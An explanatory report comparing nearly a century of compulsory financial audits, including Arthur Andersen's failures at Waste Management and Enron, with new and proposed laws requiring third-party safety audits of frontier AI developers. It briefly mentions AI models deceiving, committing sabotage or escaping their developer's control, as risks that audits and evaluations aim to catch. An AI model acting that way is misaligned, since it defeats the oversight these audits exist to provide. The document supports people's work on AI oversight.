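# Financial statement auditing as a precedent for paid third-party audits of AI developers

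## What a financial audit is and why companies buy one

In a financial statement audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a published opinion on whether they present a fair picture of the company's finances. Public companies in the United States, whose shares anyone can buy, have had to get these audits since the 1930s, and each pays the firm that audits it. Lawmakers are now applying the same arrangement to artificial intelligence. An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to buy a yearly safety audit from 2028. What should we expect from compulsory AI audits, given almost a century of compulsory financial audits?

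People who work on AI policy already compare AI audits to financial audits. In *Financial Assurance* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration called financial accounting "an obvious referent for AI assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at AI evaluation groups, universities and think tanks, treats financial auditing as both a model to copy and a source of warnings.

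### Why investors want an audit, and how it became compulsory

The managers of a company know far more about it than the people who put money into it. They also write the accounts, and they may have reasons to flatter them. Their bonuses can depend on hitting a profit figure, and analysts judge the company by similar numbers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, auditors have to look for pressures of this kind. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies; AS stands for auditing standard.)

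Investors generally cannot inspect a company's ledgers themselves. An auditor can, and publishes an opinion that all of them can use. An audit also helps an honest company, because investors have less reason to doubt what it reports.

For a long time this was a private arrangement, but the law changed after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933, which the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* traces to a Senate inquiry into Wall Street, made companies register new securities with the government and publish what investors needed to know about them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and extended disclosure duties to companies whose shares already traded. Under the two acts, independent public accountants had to certify the financial statements that companies filed.

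The audit requirement was a late addition to the 1933 bill. Early drafts required an audit only where a company's filing looked doubtful, according to the SEC Historical Society (2012). Senators then considered whether government employees should do the audits. Colonel Arthur Carter, managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, told them that public accountants were better equipped for the work than the average government agency. He and his profession could also point out that almost every company on the New York Stock Exchange already had an independent auditor. The senators agreed to use public accountants. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* reports that when Senator Barkley asked Carter who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress did not create a body to inspect auditors until almost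 seventy years later.

Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, searched the hearings, debates and reports for what Congress expected auditors to do and found remarkably little. This left later readers free to draw opposite conclusions from Congress's choice of private auditors. SEC staff took it to mean that auditors should work as an arm of government, and some argued that, on that view, auditors should report lawbreaking directly to the authorities. Others thought Congress must have valued the confidence between auditor and management, without which managers would not speak openly. The editors of Wiesen's study thought both sides had read too much into the decision. A legislature that orders AI audits can avoid this dispute by specifying in the law whom the auditor serves and what the auditor must report.

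### One audit from start to finish

An audit starts with the accounting firm's decision to take the client. The firm considers what it knows about the company, including anything that casts doubt on the managers' integrity, and the rules in the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* require it to take relevant information into account in its later work. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* also requires the firm to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". This means the auditor must be capable of impartial judgement, and a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would have to agree that it is.

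Next, the auditors work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. They study the industry, how the company earns and borrows money, what its executives' contracts reward and whether the board oversees management. They also study the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing and catching errors or breaches of its rules. The auditors have to establish that a control exists and that staff use it, so they question people, watch the work and inspect documents rather than relying on the policy manual alone.

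Then comes the testing. Checking every transaction would usually cost too much, so auditors examine the biggest or riskiest items one by one and sample from the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* contains a worked example. An auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, which gives a sample of 50, and finds overstatements of $3,000 in it. Dividing by the sampled fraction gives the projected error for the whole population:

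$3,000 ÷ (50 / 1,000) = $60,000

Auditors can sample controls in the same way, by counting how often staff failed to follow them. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on a control might accept failures in up to 5% of cases, while one who has other evidence might accept 10% or more. Such a failure does not always make the accounts wrong, since a payment without a recorded approval may still have been proper.

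There is always some chance that the 50 items misrepresent the 1,000, and a larger sample reduces it. But a larger sample doesn't help when the errors lie outside the records being tested. Auditors who ask customers to confirm the debts on a company's books will not reliably discover unrecorded debts, even if they contact every customer on the list. Software now helps auditors analyse electronic records in bulk, and the PCAOB has updated its standards to deal with it (Federal Register, 2024), but this does not solve the problem of unrecorded debts.

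Whether a $60,000 error is large depends on materiality, the threshold above which a mistake matters to the people who read the accounts. The legal test comes from the US Supreme Court, which held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Auditors have to express materiality as an amount of money before they can plan their tests. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11*, since renumbered AS 2105, they set an amount for the accounts as a whole, taking into account the company's earnings. They then set a lower amount for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because several small errors can add up to a large one.

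Suppose the tolerable misstatement for a $1 million account is $50,000. If the auditor projects an error of $10,000 from a sample, the true error could be considerably larger and still be within the limit. If the projection is close to $50,000, the true error may well exceed the limit. A projection of $60,000 is already over it.

A small illegal payment can be material if it could bring a large liability or cost the company important revenue, and so can a small deliberate misstatement, according to the PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment*. An auditor who finds such a payment must take it seriously, but PCAOB guidance acknowledges that auditors cannot ordinarily design tests to find misstatements that matter only for reasons other than their size.

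At the end of the audit, the firm signs a report to the shareholders and the board. If it is satisfied, it gives an unqualified opinion, which states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances under the applicable accounting rules. These reports are much alike because the PCAOB's *AS 3101* prescribes their contents and supplies a model text. Each must state that the accounts are management's responsibility and that the auditors examined evidence "on a test basis", and must give the year the firm began auditing the company. Most must also address critical audit matters, the points that required especially difficult judgement.

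A firm that is not satisfied can qualify its opinion, for instance because the accounts depart materially from accounting rules or because limits on the audit left it without enough evidence. Both grounds appear in the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. The firm can also give an adverse opinion, stating that the accounts are not fair, or decline to give an opinion.

### What the opinion does not promise

An auditor offers reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance", without giving a percentage. Investors often take this to mean something stronger. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* quotes John Whitehead, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, who testified in 2000 that investors have every right to "depend absolutely on the integrity" of financial statements. Auditors call the difference between what an audit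 offers and what investors expect the expectations gap.

The gap matters most with fraud. Auditors must plan for it, since reasonable assurance covers material misstatements "whether due to error or fraud". But fraud is harder to detect than error, because a dishonest manager can override controls and hide or forge documents. Auditors have also fallen short of the standard. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by the SEC's accounting staff, reports that inspectors consistently found auditors responding too weakly to warning signs. The staff had also heard that many auditors begin any discussion of fraud by listing what they are not required to do.

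Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record against deliberate fraud. They think an honest AI audit regime must either state openly that it does not cover certain kinds of deception, or pay for unusually deep access and testing and back them with strong penalties for misleading the auditor. A regime that did neither would probably recreate the expectations gap, because the public would assume that a passed audit rules out lying.

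A failing company can still receive an unqualified opinion if its accounts are honest. Auditors who have substantial doubt that the company can stay in business must add a paragraph saying so, but this doesn't require them to qualify their opinion. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that describes its weak safeguards accurately. Whether such a developer should pass depends on what the law requires the auditor to check. It would pass an audit that only verifies its claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the safeguards against outside standards as well.

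### Who pays and who relies on the result

The company under audit pays its auditor and usually chooses it. This auditee-pays model contains a conflict, because people outside the company rely on the result. William O. Douglas, who helped draft the 1933 act, and a co-author wrote that year that the law measured an accountant's duty by service to investors (quoted in Wiesen). The PCAOB likewise puts the protection of investors above the auditor's relationship with management.

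Ordinary pressures can weaken an audit without a bribe or even a conscious decision to look away. SEC staff mention managers who insist on tight deadlines or push for lower fees, and accounting firms that want good satisfaction ratings from their clients. The investors who stand to lose most from a lenient audit take no part in the conversations between managers and auditors. In the best-known failure, Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

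Having a company hire and pay its own auditor still has some advantages. An auditor needs the company's records and its staff's time, and managers may show more to a firm they trust. The company also benefits from the audit, so charging it is not unreasonable. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and declined to recommend one.

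### Testing a model and auditing a company

At the end of 2025, no frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) was buying anything like a financial audit of its safety practices. Outside assessment was voluntary, and only a few developers took part consistently. Brundage and colleagues describe confidential contracts, negotiated one at a time, that give the developer a large say over timing, scope and publication. Most evaluators got the same access as an ordinary user. They often had only days with a model, and rarely more than a few weeks.

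In that time they mostly tested models, checking whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it tends to deceive. The results are useful, but they describe one model under the conditions of the test. They do not show whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether the developer is running a more dangerous system in-house, or whether its safety staff can delay a launch. Testing the released model will not uncover an unreleased one, for the same reason that confirming recorded debts does not uncover unrecorded ones.

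To learn such things, an auditor has to examine the company by reading governance records, interviewing staff, checking security and finding out what the developer used its computing power for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the system card, a document that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks, corresponds to the financial statements, and that safety and security measures correspond to internal controls. They knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. The closest thing to an audit they identify is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They count this review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

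The translation is useful, but it does not work for materiality. Errors in sales and inventory are both sums of money, so an auditor can add them up and compare the total with a threshold. Nobody knows how to add a weak safeguard against cyberattacks to a lapse in the security of the model weights. Evaluators do not agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, and developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

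The events of 1933 suggest that a lack of standards should worry legislators less than they might expect. Authoritative accounting principles barely existed then. According to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC and accountants worked them out after audits had become compulsory, though accountants did share a unit of measurement, the dollar. Congress could, however, rely on a working profession that already audited nearly every large listed company. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations that evaluate frontier AI employed perhaps a few hundred people in total at the start of 2026. The shortage of auditors therefore looks like a harder problem than the lack of standards.

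Anyone designing a compulsory AI audit therefore has to settle three questions on which financial auditing has a long record. The first is cost, meaning how much developers will pay and how much more assurance a deeper audit buys. The second is independence, meaning whether an auditor will report bad news about the developer that chooses and pays it. The third is market concentration. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most large public companies, and AI may start with even fewer qualified auditors. The answers constrain each other. For example, a strict ban on other business ties between auditor and developer disqualifies some of the few firms able to do the work and lets the rest charge more.

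## How Arthur Andersen collapsed and what Congress changed

Arthur Andersen was the world's fifth-largest accounting firm when its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Within a year, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies, and Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed the rules for auditors. The firm was prosecuted for shredding documents, but its audits had gone wrong years earlier. Andersen's staff found serious problems at both Waste Management and Enron, and the firm approved the accounts anyway.

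### Waste Management

Andersen had audited Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company near Chicago, since before it went public in 1971. According to the SEC's settlement order, *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), Andersen regarded the company as a "crown jewel" client. From 1971 until 1997, all of Waste Management's chief financial officers and chief accounting officers were former Andersen auditors.

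In 1991 Andersen put a new partner, Robert Allgyer, in charge of its Waste Management audit. He also ran marketing for the Chicago office, which included selling other services to audit clients. Soon afterwards, Waste Management capped the audit fee but let Andersen earn more through "special work". Between 1991 and 1997 Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other work, while a related firm, Andersen Consulting, billed about $6 million more. Roughly 70% of the total was for work other than the annual audit. Andersen took its billings to the company into account when it set Allgyer's pay.

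Waste Management inflated its profits mainly by pushing current costs into later years, for instance by recording too little depreciation on its trucks and containers. In the audit for 1993, Andersen's staff identified errors totaling $128 million, enough to cut net income before special items by 12%. The company refused to correct them.

Andersen's manual required Allgyer to consult senior partners when uncorrected errors passed 8% of income, and he did. The partners compared only that year's new errors with the year's income, although the manual's preferred test also counted errors carried over from earlier years. They decided that the new errors were immaterial, and the managing partner of the whole firm agreed. Waste Management then signed a plan that typically gave it five to seven years to write off its errors, and Andersen issued an unqualified opinion. The company largely ignored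 the plan, but Andersen still approved its accounts for the next three years.

New managers reviewed the books in 1997, and in 1998 the company admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion, then the largest restatement in the SEC's history. Andersen settled with the SEC in June 2001 without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a censure and a court order not to violate the securities laws again, and paid $7 million. CNNMoney's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001) reported that this was the largest civil penalty ever assessed against one of the five biggest accounting firms. The penalty was less than a third of what Andersen and Andersen Consulting had billed the company's headquarters.

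### Enron's partnerships

Enron was an energy conglomerate and the seventh-largest public company in the United States. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) criticised Enron's board for letting Andersen do internal audit and consulting work while also serving as the outside auditor. For 2000, Andersen charged Enron about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for non-audit services, and it expected its income from Enron to reach $100 million a year. These figures come from the business professor Robert Prentice, quoted in *Accounting's Big Lie* by the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group.

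Andersen had deferred to Enron before, in its audit for 1997. It proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's income for that year from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts.

Much of the later trouble involved special purpose entities, separate legal bodies that a company sets up for particular deals. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry by a committee of Enron's board, explains that accounting rules then let a company leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet on two conditions. An independent owner had to control the entity, and that owner had to have invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets, at real risk of loss. An entity with assets of $100 million could therefore carry $97 million of debt that did not appear on Enron's balance sheet.

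Enron did not always meet even this test. When it set up an entity called Chewco in 1997, it could not find an outside investor, so an Enron employee ran Chewco and borrowed money replaced the outside investment. In November 2001 Enron had to include Chewco and two related entities in its accounts. This added more than $550 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000.

In 2000 Enron created a group of entities called the Raptors, which were supposed to protect it against falls in the value of its investments. In a genuine hedge, an outsider agrees to bear the loss. The Raptors had some outside money from a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, but they mostly held Enron shares or rights to them. If one of Enron's investments lost $100 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $100 million, and Enron would record a gain that cancelled the loss. But the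 Raptor would have to pay largely out of Enron stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself, and the Raptor could not pay if Enron's share price fell too.

Both fell in late 2000 and 2001. The Raptors accounted for more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings for the second half of 2000. Powers and colleagues believe that Enron overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

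Andersen had helped to design these deals and billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. Enron's directors then took comfort from Andersen's involvement. The inquiry describes a list of risks that directors saw before they approved the first Raptor (extracts in *Enron*, a set of law-school course materials; Baird and Picker, 2002). The list put "accounting scrutiny" first and gave Andersen's review as one of the reasons not to worry.

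According to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen dismissed the inquiry as a "self-review" meant to shift blame from Enron's leaders. The criticism has some merit. One of the three committee members had sat on Enron's board since 1985, although he took no part in judging the board's conduct, and the committee saw only some of Andersen's working papers. But Andersen had refused to let its staff give interviews, and its chief executive told Congress that in 1999 the firm had wrongly approved one of the structures.

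### The partner who objected

Andersen's Professional Standards Group, a team of technical experts, advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting. Carl Bass, a partner in the group, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Among other things, he questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster.

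When some of the Raptors ran short of money, Enron wanted to use the stronger ones to cover the weaker ones' losses. Bass and a colleague, John Stewart, concluded that Enron still had to report each entity separately. A colleague testified that the audit team under David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account in Houston, disregarded their conclusion, according to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. Andersen's experts called combining the Raptors a "black-and-white" violation of accounting principles.

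Enron complained about Carl Bass, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. An Andersen executive's handwritten note, quoted in Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, reads "Client sees need to replace Carl".

Internal review failed in two different ways. At Waste Management, the audit team raised the errors, but senior partners approved the accounts. At Enron, the technical experts objected, but the local partner went ahead anyway. For an internal review unit to restrain a firm's auditors, it needs the power to block an audit opinion, and the firm has to keep clients from choosing the unit's members.

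### The shredding and the criminal case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) sets out what happened next. In August 2001 an Enron accountant, Sherron Watkins, warned Enron's chief executive and Andersen about the company's accounts. On 9 October an Andersen lawyer, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day a senior partner said at a training meeting that if staff destroyed files under the firm's normal policy and someone sued the day after, "that's great".

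Enron announced a $1.01 billion charge against earnings on 16 October, and three days later it sent Andersen a letter showing that the SEC was investigating. On 23 October Duncan told his team to comply with the document policy, and they began destroying large amounts of paper and electronic files. The policy forbade destroying files when someone had threatened litigation. The shredding ended on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

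Andersen maintained that its Houston team did most of the destruction within one week, and that the firm had kept about 1,500 boxes of Enron papers and recovered thousands of deleted emails. In March 2002 its lawyers asked the Justice Department to defer prosecution and appoint a monitor instead. In their letter, which Baird and Picker reprint, they warned that criminal charges could destroy a firm with 28,000 partners and employees and 2,300 audit clients, or 17% of all public companies. The department published its indictment the next day. Prosecutors saw Andersen as a repeat offender because it had settled over Waste Management less than a year earlier, according to Waste360's *Balance Sheet Bunko*.

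Clients left in large numbers before the trial began. The jury deadlocked after seven days of deliberation, then deliberated for three more and in June found Andersen guilty of obstructing justice. NACDL's *Arthur Andersen, LLP v. United States*, a summary by an association of defence lawyers, argues that the conviction depended entirely on one in-house lawyer's edits to a single memo. The sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, according to the New England Biz Law Update (2005). The conviction did far more damage than the fine, because no public company could keep a convicted felon as its auditor. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August 2002. It had once employed 85,000 people worldwide, but by 2005 it had about 200, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Supreme Court overturns Arthur Andersen conviction*.

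The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 2005. The law made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade others to withhold or destroy documents, but the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The instructions also did not require jurors to link the destruction to any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind. The ruling did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and legal experts told The New York Times that the question of criminal intent remained open.

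The criminal case that destroyed Andersen was over documents, and it did not decide whether the firm's Enron audits were any good. Andersen had earlier survived a $7 million penalty for four years of false audit reports on Waste Management.

### Why the auditors gave way

Andersen could have lost Enron as a client and carried on, so fee dependence, the obvious explanation, is a poor one for the firm as a whole. If Andersen's American firm earned $100,000 for each of its 28,000 people, which is probably too low, it took in $2.8 billion a year. Enron's $52 million would have been less than 2% of that.

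Andersen's Houston office, which ran the Enron account, had more to lose than the firm as a whole. The $52 million in fees would pay for 520 people at $100,000 each, although some of them worked elsewhere. Duncan had even more at stake, because a client that makes up 2% of a firm's revenue can make up nearly all of one partner's. Prentice writes that Duncan's career "essentially hung on the success of Enron".

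The evidence on partners' pay only partly supports this account. Notes from Andersen's compensation committee mention the millions of dollars of work that Waste Management gave the firm after Allgyer took over its audit. But Allgyer got his biggest raise in 1996, partly because another company had tried to recruit him and partly because he had won new business from a public agency in Chicago. Local incentives also cannot explain why the head of the whole firm backed him.

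The SEC's order points to another pressure, which grew each year. Once an auditor has approved accounts it knows are wrong, it can correct them only by exposing its own earlier failure. By 1996, Andersen would have had to explain why it had approved the accounts for 1993, 1994 and 1995.

Consulting income gave Andersen more money to lose, and the consulting work meant that Andersen was checking deals it had helped to design. Without the consulting, Andersen would not have been checking its own work at Enron, but it would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose. One case is not enough to tell whether Andersen would have resisted pressure from Enron with only that fee at stake.

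Weak accounting rules played a smaller part. The 3% rule made it easy to hide debt, but Chewco did not meet even that requirement. Waste Management's methods also broke existing rules, and Andersen's staff knew it.

The last explanation is that nobody outside the profession inspected audits, because accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in late 2001 and looked especially hard at the Houston office, but did not review the work for Enron. An outside inspector with access to the files could have found Bass's objections and, at Waste Management, a signed list of problems that the company had promised to fix. But the inspector might not have picked those files in time.

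### WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

According to the Project On Government Oversight, it was unclear even after Enron's collapse whether Congress would act. A second scandal prompted it to act. In June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. A company deducts running costs from profit at once but spreads the cost of an investment over many years, so the misclassification made WorldCom look far more profitable than it was. The method was much simpler than the Raptors, and WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered it. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

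The main changes were these:

- The new PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines auditors.
- Auditors may not sell audit clients bookkeeping, internal audit, financial computer systems and several other services.
- An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and must approve any other work the auditor does.
- The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave a client's audit after five years.
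- A firm cannot audit a company whose top finance executives worked on its audit, as employees of the firm, within the previous year.
- The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts.
- Under Section 404, managers must assess the company's internal controls, and at larger companies the auditor must attest to them.
- Companies must disclose important off-balance-sheet arrangements.
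- Executives may not mislead or coerce the auditor.
- Auditors must keep their working papers for a set number of years.
- Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun, faces up to 20 years in prison.

Most of these changes correspond to something that went wrong at Andersen. Congress moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee, but it kept the system in which companies pay their own auditors, which the Project On Government Oversight regards as the fundamental problem.

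The Waste Management case is a reason to doubt how much this achieves on its own. Allgyer told the company's audit committee about the uncorrected errors in March 1994. A year later, he and Andersen's managing partner complained to the committee that managers had not carried out the agreed plan. The company continued to issue false accounts for two more years. One member of the committee had been a manager at Andersen and then Waste Management's chief financial officer.

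### What would carry over to an auditor of AI developers

AI auditors would probably depend more on each client's fees than Andersen did. Andersen had 2,300 audit clients, while a specialist AI auditor might have five. If they paid equal fees, each would supply 20% of the auditor's revenue, about ten times Enron's share on the estimate above. The whole organisation would then be in Duncan's position. A large accounting firm could more easily afford to lose an AI developer's fees, but the partner who led its AI work might not be able to afford the loss.

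An AI auditor could also end up checking its own advice, as Andersen did with the Raptors. The people who know how to test a model's safeguards are often the people a developer would hire to improve them. An organisation that did both would be judging its own work, even if its fee for the advice were small.

Vague rules would matter more in AI audits than they did at Enron. Andersen's experts could call Enron's accounting for the Raptors a clear violation because written principles existed, and the audit team at Waste Management could calculate that the errors amounted to 12% of income. An auditor who thinks an AI developer's safeguard is too weak can rarely point to a comparable rule or number. A colleague could therefore overrule that auditor more easily, and an outsider would have more trouble showing later that the colleague was wrong.

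Auditors of AI developers would also feel pressure to stay consistent with their earlier reports. An auditor that passed a developer's security last year cannot easily fail the same arrangements this year without admitting a mistake. Changing the lead partner helps a little, but the new partner still works for the firm that signed the earlier report.

The lack of an outside inspector is the easiest of these problems for a legislature to fix, because it can create one before the first audit takes place. The inspector would need the freedom to choose which audits to examine, including those of the largest developers, and the law would have to require auditors to keep their working papers. Inspection may also matter more in AI than in finance. The fall in Enron's investments and share price exposed the problems in its accounts and drew attention to its auditor. A developer with poor safeguards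 can stay profitable for years, so a lenient audit might go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

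## What AI laws and bills would make developers buy

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to make AI developers buy an outside compliance audit, which checks whether a developer has followed the law and kept its own promises. A bill in Congress would extend this requirement nationwide and make the very largest developers also pay for an adequacy assessment, which checks whether their safeguards are good enough. A developer that promises little and does all of it can pass a compliance audit with safeguards that would fail an adequacy assessment.

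### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and some industry trade groups opposed it.

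The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The audit therefore does not cover harms such as biased hiring decisions.

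From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out its written rules for assessing and reducing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer decides what to promise on each topic.

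The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Every year the developer must hire a third party to check its compliance with the part of the act that contains these duties. One of these duties is to comply with the framework, so the auditor has to check the developer's own promises as well as the legal formalities. The act does not specify what period each audit must cover, so the first one could examine a framework that had bound the developer for only a few weeks.

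Legislators argued about who could do the audits. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee in May 2026 that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing them, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments followed, and Curran later became a co-sponsor. The auditor must now have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But there is no licence, exam or register, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects a small field of auditors. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

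A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract would count. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. The act does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. Arthur Andersen's partner in Houston faced the same risk of losing a client.

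The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict taking notes, making copies and keeping documents. Some limits are sensible, because a leak could help someone steal a model. But an auditor who leaves with no notes has no working papers, so nobody could properly check the audit afterwards.

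In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the rules, and disclose the audit methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

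The developer makes the redactions and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes. State officials who ask for the report receive it subject to the same redactions. Investors can read a financial audit opinion in full, but it is short and much the same for every company. An Illinois audit report should contain far more about the particular developer, though parts may be redacted.

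Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An unfavourable report carries no penalty of its own, though a list of material deviations would help the attorney general identify violations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find such problems early.

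### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing threshold as Illinois but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. Both figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A very large developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

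The federal tests cover different companies from the Illinois one. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million in revenue would need a federal audit, but its revenue is far too low for Illinois to require one. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent only $300 million on AI would need an Illinois audit if its model passed the computing threshold, but not a federal one. The federal tests seem better aimed, because a developer can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers.

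The federal bill would require large developers to buy a compliance audit every year. It copies much of the Illinois wording, including the ban on financial interests, the rule that payment may not depend on results, and the contents of the report. It gives the auditor somewhat better access, since it lists the developer's staff and computer systems as well as its documents. But the audit would check only whether the developer had complied with its own framework, whereas the Illinois audit covers all the duties in the relevant part of the act.

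Very large developers would need this audit too, and would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The IVO would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. The IVO examines the developer, including its internal use of models, and reports at least every six months. The report goes to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold it back or edit it first.
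2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. The developer sends the department a summary of the findings, with this opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must send a further report within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Ordinary financial audits don't work this quickly. An auditor usually reports on a year that has already ended, whereas an IVO would be expected to notice trouble while the developer could still prevent it.

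The bill has no payment clause for this second tier. A very large developer must "retain" an IVO, which implies that it pays, but the ban on tying fees to results appears only in the rules for the compliance audit. The department would have to write regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, and these could extend the ban to IVOs. Putting the ban in the bill would be safer, since the IVO's judgement is much more valuable to a developer than the compliance auditor's.

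Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, and OpenAI supports it. The House referred it to committee, and it has not become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it did pass, it could displace the Illinois audit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Trahan, who supports the bill, says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in third-party auditing, catastrophic-risk transparency and incident reporting, and names the Illinois act as one of the bill's targets.

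### California and the European Union

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for IVOs and a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating IVOs, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The register must be fully running a year later, as de Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Neither law requires an audit of any model. Nor do the existing laws on frontier developers in California and New York, which only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

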